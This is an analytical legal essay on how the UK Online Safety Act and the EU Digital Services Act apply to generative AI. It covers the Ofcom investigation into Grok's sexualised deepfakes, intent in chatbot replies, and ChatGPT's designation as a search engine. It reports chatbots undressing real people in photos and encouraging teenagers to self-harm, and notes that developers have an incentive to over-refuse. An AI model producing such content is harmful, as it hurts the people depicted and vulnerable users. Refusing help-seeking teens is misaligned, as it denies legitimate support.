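Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X said Grok would stop undressing real people in images in places where this is illegal. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

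Ofcom could investigate X because X is clearly a user-to-user service and other users were seeing the images. As in its other cases, Ofcom is judging whether the company took appropriate steps rather than ruling on each picture. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), one issue is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Giving millions of users an image generator that can edit photographs of strangers seems to be such a change.

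On 3 February, however, Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to standalone Grok, asks it to undress her and keeps the result. No other user encounters the picture. If he makes the same picture on X and posts it, X's duties on illegal content apply. Standalone Grok could be a search service when it looks things up online, but that would not extend the Act to a picture it generated without searching.

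Ofcom was still considering a case against xAI under the pornography rule, which applies whether or not content is shared. The case would test whether children could reach pornographic material. It would do little to protect the colleague, because a man who passed an age check could still make the picture.

Other laws apply to the private image. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The man would therefore be committing a crime, but xAI would have no duty under the Online Safety Act to stop its software from helping him. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is investigating X and xAI, including whether they had safeguards against generating such images. The European Commission opened its own investigation in January.

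X might still argue that Grok's public replies are not user-generated content because the provider's side controls Grok. Winston Taylor's analysis of provider-controlled bots would support that argument, although it does not discuss X. Ofcom could reasonably answer that a user who tells Grok to undress someone in a public thread is using an automated tool to make an image that others will see. Under section 236, content also does not stop being user-generated just because the provider's tool publishes it.

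On 14 October 2026, Ofcom set aside the case's questions about protecting children, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that, in certain circumstances, accounts that had not completed X's age check could still open pornography behind it. Ofcom said that this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it immediately.

In early December, eleven months after it began, the investigation was still open and had not established whether X's safeguards were good enough. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists no provisional decision, and Ofcom has promised an update before the end of the year. A breach could cost X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

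### An oversight or a sensible boundary?

The government regards the exclusion of standalone chatbots as a mistake to correct. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports that the government promised to "shut a legal loophole". Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Act.

The loophole was only partly an oversight. By the time the Act became law in October 2023, its drafters had considered tools that generate content for one user and show it to nobody else. They regulated these tools if they made pornographic pictures, but left out text. It is unclear from the Act's wording whether they considered chatbot conversations and decided not to cover them, or had only image generators in mind.

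Reasonable arguments support leaving private chatbot use unregulated. A novelist who drafts a torture scene with a chatbot has published nothing, and most people would not want a regulator to treat the draft like a post. Winston Taylor compares Replika to a game in which players never meet, and few people expect the Online Safety Act to cover such games. The Act also exempts emails, text messages and live one-to-one calls. If companies had to prevent harm in private chats, they would probably inspect those chats more closely, including chats in which teenagers confide things they have told nobody else.

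The comparisons are weaker for children's chatbots than for the novelist. Emails and calls are exchanges between people, and the phone company does not supply half of the conversation. The Act also does not exempt private communication in general. It defines "content" to include anything communicated privately over an internet service, and it can cover ordinary messaging apps. Single-player games and standalone chatbots are both outside the Act, but a rating body can examine a game's fixed content, while a standalone chatbot is hard to rate.

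The better argument for a boundary is based on who the author is. An adult who uses a chatbot to write or draw something lawful decides what to make and what to do with it, so the software is close to a private tool. The company is much closer to a publisher with one reader when a ten-year-old asks a question and believes the answer. The Act's sharing test doesn't separate these situations, because both fall outside the user-to-user rules if the chat is private. A draft that a novelist writes with the chatbot does come under those rules if she shares it with a writing group on the same service.

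The test also gives developers an incentive to remove features that may help users. If the homework chatbot's developer found the duties too expensive, it could end them by removing group chat and web search. The chatbot might then get more facts wrong, and the girl's classmates would no longer see what it told her.

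## How the UK plans to apply illegal content duties to generated answers

Extending the Online Safety Act to standalone chatbots would require their developers to tackle illegal content. But many offences depend on intent, and it is often unclear whose intent is behind a chatbot's reply.

For example, the Act makes it a crime to encourage another person to seriously harm themselves, but only with intent to encourage or assist the harm. If a man messages a depressed fourteen-year-old that cutting herself would help and that she should do it tonight, a moderator can easily infer his intent. But if a chatbot generates the same message, no person wrote it, and software that picks tokens by probability has no intent in the legal sense.

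The illegal content duties cover only content that meets the Online Safety Act's definition of illegal. An analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, notes that these duties do not require a service to act on a reply that falls outside that definition.

Images are often easier to moderate. Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material is already illegal in the UK, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), so a moderator can usually judge such an image by looking at it. Fraud and encouraging self-harm depend much more on what the person intended.

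### Whose intention counts?

Section 192 of the Act, *Providers' judgements about the status of content*, sets the test services must use to decide whether content is illegal. A service must consider all relevant information that is reasonably available to it. What counts as reasonably available depends partly on the service's size and on whether people or software make the judgement. The service must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the mental ones, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. This is a lower standard than a criminal court applies.

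Subsection 7 deals with bots. The service considers the conduct and intent of a person assumed to control the bot, or of the actual controller if the service knows who that is. This works well for a network of fake accounts that post investment scams, because a platform can infer that whoever runs the accounts is trying to defraud people, even if it has no idea who that is.

Judging content by the intention of whoever controls a bot works less well for chatbots. If a bully in a class group chat tells the homework chatbot to write a message urging a girl to hurt herself, he arguably controls the bot, and his intention is obvious. But if the girl confides in a chatbot alone and it encourages her to hurt herself, the only user is the victim. Her intention can't supply the intent the offence requires, because the offence is about encouraging another person.

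It is more natural to treat the developer as the person in control, since it runs the chatbot and writes its instructions. However, the developer has probably instructed the model never to encourage self-harm, which is good evidence that it intended to prevent such encouragement, and carelessness would not amount to intention.

A court would probably resist the argument that a developer intends such replies because it knows some will occur. English courts can sometimes find that people intended a result if they knew it was virtually certain. If a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and its developer knows that 1 in 100,000 will contain such a reply, about 100 of these replies a day are virtually certain. But the same reasoning would suggest that carmakers intend the road deaths they know will happen.

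On a strict reading, then, there may be nobody with the required intention, and the chatbot's words would be lawful even if the same words would be illegal from the man. A more generous reading would let the service imagine a typical person in control of the bot and ask what that person would have meant. That would give a sensible result here, but subsection 7 also refers to the actual controller where the service knows who it is, and the developer of a standalone chatbot knows that it is the controller.

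Section 226(15), in *“Provider” of internet service*, treats whoever offers a generating tool as controlling its content. This rule only identifies the provider of a service that is neither a user-to-user service nor a search service, such as a pornographic image generator. It does not attribute a criminal intention to that provider.

The two provisions currently apply to different products, because section 192 covers judgements by user-to-user and search services. Even if new rules applied both provisions to standalone chatbots, the developer would be the person in control, and the service would still have to consider what the developer intended.

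Ministers could remove the problem by requiring developers to judge a generated reply as if a person had sent it. Yan described the government's proposal as letting ministers amend any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. Developers would still need to consider the conversation around the reply, since the same sentence could be a villain's dialogue in a novelist's draft. They would at least have the whole conversation, which a social network often lacks when judging a single post.

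### Detecting images nobody has seen before

Many moderation tools look for copies. The UK government's *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* distinguishes two kinds of hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints. A cryptographic hash finds only identical files, because changing one pixel normally changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash can also find edited copies, because a slight change to the picture changes the hash only slightly.

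A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares. It records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the rest, producing a 64-digit fingerprint. A slightly darkened copy might differ from the original in 3 digits, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. If the service treats a difference of 5 digits or fewer as a match, it will catch the darkened copy. A higher limit would catch more of the heavily edited copies but also flag more innocent pictures.

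A newly generated illegal picture is usually not a copy of anything on the list, so its fingerprint will not match. If someone generates 1,000 different illegal images, adding the first to the list will help stop people sharing that image but will probably not catch the other 999.

Hash matching could still help an image generator's developer check the photographs that users upload for editing. It would find known abuse images, but not a holiday photograph of a colleague whom a user wants the software to undress, because that photograph is harmless until the software changes it.

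On 16 November 2026, Ofcom recommended that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) lists a new code for user-to-user services on this "unknown content", along with changes to four existing codes.

Such technology generally uses a classifier, which can assess new images, but its mistakes matter a great deal when illegal images are rare. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10 million uploads are illegal, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would find 90 illegal images and flag about 10,000 legal ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images would be illegal. This is why a service can't safely ban every user whose picture a classifier flags.

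The November recommendation on unidentified material covers only images, so it would not help with a written reply that encourages self-harm. Ofcom's 2025 consultation also proposed automated tools for detecting fraud and illegal suicide content. Ofcom now plans to consult in spring 2027 on detecting a broader range of harms. Classifying text would be further complicated by section 192, which may require a judgement about somebody's intention.

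Ofcom's other recommendations vary in how easily they apply to generative systems. Ofcom wants services to ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual abuse content, and a standalone image generator could ban users for generating it even if they never share it. Ofcom also wants services to remove illegal content from children's recommendation feeds, but this is harder to apply to a chatbot that talks to one child, because it has no feed.

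None of the November changes has taken effect yet. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, explained in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026) that either House of Parliament has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they will apply 21 days later.

### New offences for image generators

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, criminalises making or supplying certain image generators. Section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators* (2026), makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the offence targets AI models optimised for this purpose. Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, creates a similar offence of making or supplying the "nudify" tools described earlier. Osborne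 Clarke notes that both offences apply to companies as well as individuals.

These offences avoid much of the difficulty with generated content because they concern the tool. An optimised model is a file that somebody can copy, sell or keep on a laptop, so police can seize it even before it generates any pictures. The maker's purpose is also easier to establish than the intention behind a single reply, because someone who trains a model on abuse images and advertises the result will struggle to claim that its output was accidental.

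For the same reason, the offences probably do not cover an ordinary image generator whose output filter occasionally fails, because nobody made it to produce illegal images. A general image editor that readily undresses people on request is a harder case. Its developer could say it made the tool for editing photographs, while a prosecutor could point to how people plainly used it and what the developer did after finding out.

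The offence on abuse-image generators also covers possession, which creates a problem for safety testers who want to know what a dangerous model can do. A UK government factsheet published while the Bill was before Parliament gives the maximum sentence as five years and describes a power to let relevant organisations possess such generators for purposes like testing. In July 2026, the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

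The Act also requires user-to-user and search services to deal with reported intimate images within 48 hours. This duty again applies only if someone has shared a picture or made it available through search. If the man keeps the picture of his colleague on his own computer, a social network has nothing to take down.

### The chatbot offence that the Lords wanted

In March 2026, the House of Lords tried to go much further. It approved amendments requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks of their chatbots, with up to five years' imprisonment for breaches (Figueiredo, *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*, 2026). One proposed clause debated on 18 March would make it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, including language promoting terrorism or real-world violence (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill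 Debate*, 2026). A separate offence would cover supplying a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content.

Making it an offence to supply a harmful chatbot would avoid the question of whose intention lay behind a reply, because the crime would be putting the product on the market. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, quoted by Parallel Parliament, cited Sewell Setzer, an American boy who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot, in support of this approach. In the Commons, the Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage argued that harmful AI products should never reach the market, according to Parallel Parliament.

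If courts took the word "produces" literally, the first offence could make a developer a criminal for one bad reply in 10 million conversations, even though no amount of testing could rule out such a reply. The risk-assessment offence was much fairer, because a developer knows whether it has done an assessment.

The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. It had opposed 27 of the Lords' 532 amendments to the whole Bill, the House of Commons Library (2026) reports. On 16 April, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who led the campaign for the chatbot offence, asked the Lords to insist on six amendments. She complained that ministers had agreed to meet only after tabling their own alternative, Parallel Parliament records.

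Law firms disagree about what the final Act covers. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* says it creates an offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate prohibited content, and Wiggin says the same. Osborne Clarke, writing five weeks after the Bill became law, lists the offences on image generators but no chatbot offence, and concludes that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

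Osborne Clarke is probably right. The offence appears to have been dropped before the Bill became law, leaving ministers with a power to write regulations. Kidron would not have needed to ask the Lords to insist on the amendments unless the Commons had rejected them. Clyde & Co's and Wiggin's descriptions closely match the wording proposed in March, which suggests they relied on an earlier version of the Bill. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), summarising the final text, describes chatbots as "set to be brought into scope" of the illegal content rules.

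### The power and the December consultation

That power is in a new section 216A of the Online Safety Act. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, its two purposes are to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The second purpose fits cases where a user is trying to commit a crime, such as the man who undresses a colleague in a photograph. His intention is clear, and the service's role is to make the crime harder. The case of the girl whose chatbot encourages her to hurt herself must come under the first purpose, so it still raises the question of intention.

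The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes how ministers could use regulations to give AI services duties similar to the existing ones on illegal content and require them to report child sexual abuse material. Ministers could exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds below which the duties do not apply. The regulations could also give Ofcom powers to demand information, issue codes and enforce the rules. They would cover foreign services that people in the UK can use if there are reasonable grounds to believe those services pose a material risk of significant harm there.

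British lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament through regulations. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but they cannot normally amend them. The government justifies the power by saying that it did not yet have enough evidence about which duties would work, and that waiting for another suitable bill would take too long.

On 8 December 2026, the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation covers which services should be subject to the rules and what they should have to do. The services under consideration include chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. These tools matter because an AI agent that can send emails could carry out a fraud as well as write the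 script for one.

Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government proposes a new category of AI services, which Ofcom would oversee. If generating content were enough to put a service in this category, the homework chatbot's developer could no longer avoid the illegal content duties by removing group chat and web search. The government is asking only how to close this gap.

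Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and reduce that risk. This duty suits a generative system better than taking down individual replies, because it also covers future replies. Ofcom could investigate providers that fail to comply and fine them up to the Act's existing maximum, which for a large company is 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue.

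The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Developers may not have to comply for some time after that. The original Act's illegal content duties took effect about 17 months after it became law, because Ofcom first had to write and consult on codes.

The UK government's promise has also narrowed. In February 2026, it said it would force "all AI chatbot providers" to follow the illegal content duties, but by December DCMS was describing proposals under which "more" chatbots must protect people. This may only be cautious wording, since the power allows exemptions, but the choice of exemptions will matter. A threshold based only on the number of users could exempt some of the worst products, because a small company can run a dangerous companion chatbot, and companions did much worse than general assistants in the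 Brewster study of teenagers' health crises.

### Is the Online Safety Act the right law to extend?

In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2026) doubts that amendments can repair a law whose foundations Smith considers defective. Smith predicts repeated swings between flexible duties and detailed rules, and between leaving decisions to Ofcom and taking them back into legislation. The article does not discuss the plans for AI services, but those plans could easily repeat the pattern.

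Smith considers it a basic requirement that companies can predict with reasonable certainty what they have to do. In an August 2025 post on the blog Cyberleagle, Smith noted that one of Ofcom's 2025 proposals asked some platforms to evaluate detection technology against general criteria, without setting concrete parameters for how it should operate. A company that followed this process in good faith might still not know whether Ofcom would accept the result.

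The homework chatbot's developer could face the same uncertainty. If the duty is only to reduce the risk of illegal replies, the developer won't know whether one illegal reply in 100,000 conversations is good enough. Ofcom could set a figure, but it would have to specify which conversations count and how to measure failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. It could instead require particular filters or instructions, which would be easy to check but could soon be out of date.

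Provider size is another difficulty. Smith cites a government estimate that 80% of the 25,000 UK providers covered by the original Bill had fewer than ten employees, and warns against designing the rules around huge social networks. Many chatbot developers are small too. Three people who build a homework chatbot on a model rented from a large AI company can change its instructions and add a filter, but they usually can't retrain the model. The large company is best able to fix some of the faults, but others could come from a careless instruction the three wrote, so a duty on only one party would leave some faults uncovered.

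Smith also emphasises users' freedom of expression, which companies can restrict by removing lawful material as a precaution. A chatbot's developer has a similar incentive to make it refuse too much. The simplest way to avoid illegally encouraging self-harm is to refuse to discuss it at all, but that would also turn away a teenager who wants help to stop.

Supporters of the Act complain that Ofcom has been too slow and cautious. In evidence that Smith quotes, Ofcom replies that it has to consult, rely on robust evidence and take account of human rights law. Tailoring rules to chatbots will probably slow Ofcom down further, because there are fewer established practices to copy.

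The government's case for the power partly answers Smith. In its memorandum, the government accepts that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks and so need more tailored duties. It argues that regulations can still be predictable, because the new duties must resemble existing ones and the power covers only specified risks. Tailoring and predictability conflict to some extent, since copying the existing duties more closely would make the regulations easier to predict but would also bring in more procedures built for posts. The consultation is a chance to keep the risk assessment, which suits chatbots, and replace the parts that depend on a stored item.

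### Lawful replies that are unsuitable for children

In the DCMS announcement, Murray said parents should not have to guess what a chatbot tells their child in private. The new power can address only part of that worry, because it is limited to illegal content and priority offences.

A gruesome description of a shrapnel wound is legal, and so is much bad dieting advice, even if a chatbot gives it every evening to a girl preoccupied with her weight. A chatbot's sexual conversation with a fourteen-year-old may also fall outside the illegal content duties. An adult who sends a child sexual messages for sexual gratification commits a crime, but a chatbot has no such purpose, and its developer is more likely to be motivated by money.

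User-to-user and search services already have separate duties to protect children from some lawful content. If a homework chatbot searches several websites, its developer may therefore have to protect children from harmful but lawful answers based on those results. The memorandum does not list these child protection duties among those that regulations under section 216A could copy. A standalone version that gave the same answers would have only the illegal content duties, so part of the present inconsistency would remain.

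The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 also lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features, which could affect lawful conversations. According to Osborne Clarke, the consultation that preceded the use of this power asked about minimum ages for chatbots, limits on their features and limits on how long children can use them. A ban on romantic role-play for under-16s would address a risk that the illegal content duties may miss. A minimum age or a time limit would do less to protect the ten-year-old who is allowed to use a homework chatbot, since asking one question about the trenches takes less than a minute.

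## How the EU Digital Services Act came to treat ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU has put ChatGPT in an existing legal category, while the UK government is consulting on a new one for AI services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the "very large online search engines" that it supervises under the Digital Services Act, alongside Google Search and Bing. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce the harm ChatGPT may cause across society. Lawmakers finished the Act in 2022 without planning for chatbots, and it is still unclear how much of ChatGPT counts as search.

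### Three definitions and one private reply

A company's duties under the Act depend on what kind of service it runs. A hosting service stores information that users provide, and it is also an online platform if it makes that information public at their request, as a social network does with a post. Article 3(j), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries on any subject to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. The service returns results "in any format" in which related information can be found.

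If a girl asks ChatGPT what shrapnel does to a face, and it answers in a private chat without searching the web, that reply fits none of the three definitions. Other parts of ChatGPT come closer to fitting them.

| Category | Why the private reply doesn't fit | Part of ChatGPT that fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | The model wrote the reply, so no user provided it | Questions and files that users enter |
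| Online platform | Only one person can see it | Custom versions of ChatGPT that users publish |
| Online search engine | ChatGPT did not search any websites | Answers based on a web search |

Lawyers disagree most about hosting. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that replies don't meet the definition of hosting but argue that prompts do. Users write the prompts, and by starting a conversation they implicitly ask ChatGPT to store them, because it could not otherwise continue the conversation. They cite an opposing 2023 paper, in which Hacker and colleagues argue that users request information from such models but hardly provide it. Hacker and colleagues also point to an EU Court of Justice ruling that a company can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting users' content. ChatGPT goes further than promoting content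 because it writes the replies itself.

These positions are compatible because a company can store a user's question and also be the author of the answer. But the girl's parents are worried about the answer, so it doesn't help them much if OpenAI counts as the host of her question.

The case for calling part of ChatGPT an online platform is stronger. Paying users can write instructions, upload files and publish the result as a "custom GPT", which any registered user can find and use. If a history teacher publishes one about the Somme, its instructions and files are clearly information that a user provided and asked OpenAI to make public. But nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, so outsiders cannot tell whether custom GPTs alone would reach the threshold for a very large platform.

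The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests a reason not to label ChatGPT a platform. Platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post, and OpenAI would have an obvious interest in using the label to argue that ChatGPT's replies are also somebody else's content. That argument would be legally weak, because the protection covers only information that a user provided, and a company can host some material while writing the rest.

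### The argument for calling ChatGPT a search engine

Vermeulen and Lemoine, who advise on technology law in Brussels, first explored how the Commission could designate ChatGPT in a 2023 paper, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) restates their argument that, under Article 3(j), a service is a search engine if it lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that ChatGPT's web access lets them do so. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) adds that the format of the answer doesn't matter, because the definition does not require links.

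Because the definition includes the words "in principle", ChatGPT can qualify even though some websites block it. Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, according to Lorente and Gardhouse, and nobody doubts that it is a search engine. The EU definition is still narrower than the UK's. If the homework chatbot searched only an online encyclopaedia and a museum's website, it would be a search service in the UK but not a search engine in the EU.

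The best evidence that a written answer can count as a search result is Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products. The recital describes a chatbot that searches the web, adds what it finds to its existing knowledge and generates a single output, and treats this as a way of providing a search engine. A recital only guides interpretation, and this one belongs to a different law from the Digital Services Act, but it shows that EU lawmakers had considered almost exactly what ChatGPT does.

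The argument is weakest on the requirement that a search engine be an "intermediary service". The Act lists three kinds of intermediary: services that transmit data, services that keep temporary copies to speed up transmission, and hosting services. It does not specify which of these a search engine is. Lorente and Gardhouse choose hosting, as does Verfassungsblog, because ChatGPT stores what users enter. If Hacker and colleagues are right that models like ChatGPT are not hosts, ChatGPT may not be an intermediary, in which case it could not be a search engine either. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor quoted in The Next Web, sees ChatGPT as partly a search engine, partly a platform and partly something closer to a publisher of its own content.

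This objection is much stronger when ChatGPT answers without searching the web, because no other website is involved. When it does search, it acts as an intermediary between the user and other people's websites, even if it rewrites what it finds there. Google and Bing also generate summaries above their links. And if a search engine had to fit neatly into one of the three kinds of intermediary, Google's status would be in doubt, although the Act plainly intends to cover it.

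Lorente and Gardhouse argue that even these replies should count. They reason that a model trained on much of the internet has stored much of its content, so answering from memory does the same job as looking something up in an index. They call it overly formalist to exclude such replies because of the technology behind them. However, Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and a model working from memory does not search any. They also concede that one can no longer trace what the model has learned to particular sources. A court would have to read the definition very broadly to accept their argument, and would then struggle to explain why a quiz app with a language model is not a search engine too.

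Verfassungsblog also makes an economic case, citing a finding that publishers expect search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, partly because people read generated summaries instead of visiting websites. This is a good reason to want OpenAI to assess its effect on the media, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT meets the definition. The article acknowledges that compliance is expensive, with estimates of $150 million to €260 million a year for one large platform.

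### What the Commission decided

When OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission was cautious at first and said it was assessing the figure. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reports that the Commission also said large AI models could come under the Act if a company integrated them into another service.

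By the time of the designation, ChatGPT's user count was 159.1 million, averaged over the six months to 31 March 2026, against a threshold of 45 million (Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026)). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, and notes that the companies supply these numbers and the Commission does not vouch for their methods. This hardly matters for ChatGPT, because OpenAI would have had to overstate its users more than threefold for the true number to fall below the threshold.

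In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission reasoned that ChatGPT can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The designated services have four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties.

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid", acknowledging that it does more than search, but did not explain in its announcement which duties cover the other functions. In early September, The Next Web reported that the Commission had not yet published the full decision. It also cited a Politico report that the designation leaves conversations largely uncovered. Under that interpretation, the Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when the user then discusses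 whom to vote for.

The Commission has separated parts of a product before. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it designated Snapchat for its social networking but not its messaging, and PPC Land reports that it designated WhatsApp for its Channels feature. Users of those apps can see whether they are posting publicly or sending a private message. In ChatGPT, the software determines when to search, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. A girl who asks which museums have exhibits about the trenches and then asks about shrapnel could get one answer based on a search and another generated without one, in the same chat and tone.

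Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way to cover both the search and chat functions. Under Article 34, a designated company must assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and the chat function may qualify as one. This is a much better argument than calling every reply a search, because it treats chat as different from search and relies only on the close connection between them.

The two functions also overlap a lot in practice. If the same model writes both kinds of answer, OpenAI can't properly assess how it describes violence after a search without learning something about how it describes violence in general. Any improvement to the model's training would probably affect both. The bigger gap concerns harms that develop over many conversations and don't involve search. For example, a lonely fourteen-year-old who tells ChatGPT about his day every evening may never trigger a search.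 Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told Politico that emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design fall outside its strongest obligations.

The AI Act does not fill this gap either. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, but the official guidance concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, autonomous hacking and loss of control. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that it focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights.

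### What reporting a reply can achieve

The procedure in Article 16 for reporting illegal content applies to hosting services, so it covers ChatGPT only where ChatGPT hosts something. A reply written by the model probably does not count as hosted content under the Act.

If a mother reports an illegal reply in her son's private chat, deleting it doesn't protect any other child. Her notice must also give the reply's location, but a private reply has no address that a moderator could open without access to her son's account.

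A report can achieve more if the boy has shared the conversation. ChatGPT users can create a link that lets anyone read a chat. If he posts that link to his class, his mother can report it and OpenAI can disable it before more children open it. Reporting a harmful custom GPT is more effective still, because OpenAI can remove the whole character or tool, as with the clones on Character.AI.

Reports of private replies are mainly useful as evidence of a fault in the system. Article 16 does not require OpenAI to look for that fault, but the duties to assess and reduce risk arguably do.

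### Assessing risk, and whether a new model counts

Articles 34 and 35 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contain the duties that best suit generated output. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks from how their services work and how people use them. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. Its examples include changing a service's design, testing and adapting its algorithms, and offering parental controls.

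All of these measures change how the service responds in future, so they work whether or not there is a stored item to remove. But the Act does not set a maximum failure rate. OpenAI could decide that harmful replies to 1 in 100,000 questions about self-harm are an acceptable risk, and the Commission would have to show why they are not.

In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission criticised Meta for not properly assessing the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It also found that the risk had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports, and that Meta had failed to learn from experience or give users adequate tools for reporting scams. These findings are provisional and Meta can contest them. If the Commission applies the same standard to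 ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to estimate how often harmful replies occur, not just state that it takes self-harm seriously. Such estimates are difficult to make by sampling when failures are rare.

A company must assess risks at least once a year, and before it deploys "functionalities" that are likely to have a critical impact on those risks. OpenAI can change its models several times between annual assessments. If a new model doesn't count as a functionality, OpenAI could deploy it without assessing its risks until the next annual review.

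On a narrow reading, replacing the model behind an existing chat window usually doesn't add a functionality, meaning something the service can do, such as edit photographs or hold a spoken conversation. This reading also has practical advantages, because requiring a full assessment for every small update would give OpenAI a reason to delay updates that make ChatGPT safer. Before the designation, MLex raised the possibility that the Act would slow the arrival of new models in Europe.

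But a model update can affect safety more than a new button does. As an invented example, suppose ChatGPT holds 10 million conversations a day in the EU, and an update raises the share with a dangerous reply from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. Dangerous conversations would rise from 100 to 500 a day, though the app would look the same. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT almost stopped naming crisis hotlines in replies about depression after its teen settings launched. It would be odd to exempt a change that large from assessment because users see no new feature.

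The wider reading is therefore more sensible, at least for major updates. The words "critical impact" already exclude trivial changes, but a company often can't tell whether an update is trivial until it has tested it. OpenAI would need to run a short set of tests on every update and a full assessment when the results changed substantially. Neither article explicitly requires this, and the company makes the initial judgement itself.

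The Commission can penalise a company for a poor risk assessment, but the process is slow. It designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land. For a chatbot, those two years could easily cover several generations of models, so the evidence might describe a version that nobody uses any more.

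### Auditors, researchers and children

Under Article 37, designated companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. An auditor can obtain internal records that ChatGPT users never see, such as the results of safety tests that OpenAI ran before an update. Since OpenAI chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor might be too lenient. Auditors can check whether OpenAI tests carefully, but they can't read every conversation, so they can't certify what ChatGPT will say to a particular child.

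Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Others can use whatever is publicly accessible on the service's interface. The public route is valuable on a social network, where researchers can collect millions of posts, but much less so on ChatGPT, where most conversations are private. On ChatGPT, the public route might cover little more than published custom GPTs.

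Vetted access could fill a serious gap in the evidence, because outsiders don't know how often real teenagers bring up a crisis. OpenAI could supply that figure, along with failure rates by subject and model version, without handing over anyone's chats. The law does not guarantee quick access. Germany's regulator had received eight applications for data access by the end of 2025, PPC Land reports, and the applicants withdrew six of them. The charity AlgorithmWatch is already using the vetted route to study whether Google's generated summaries divert readers from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

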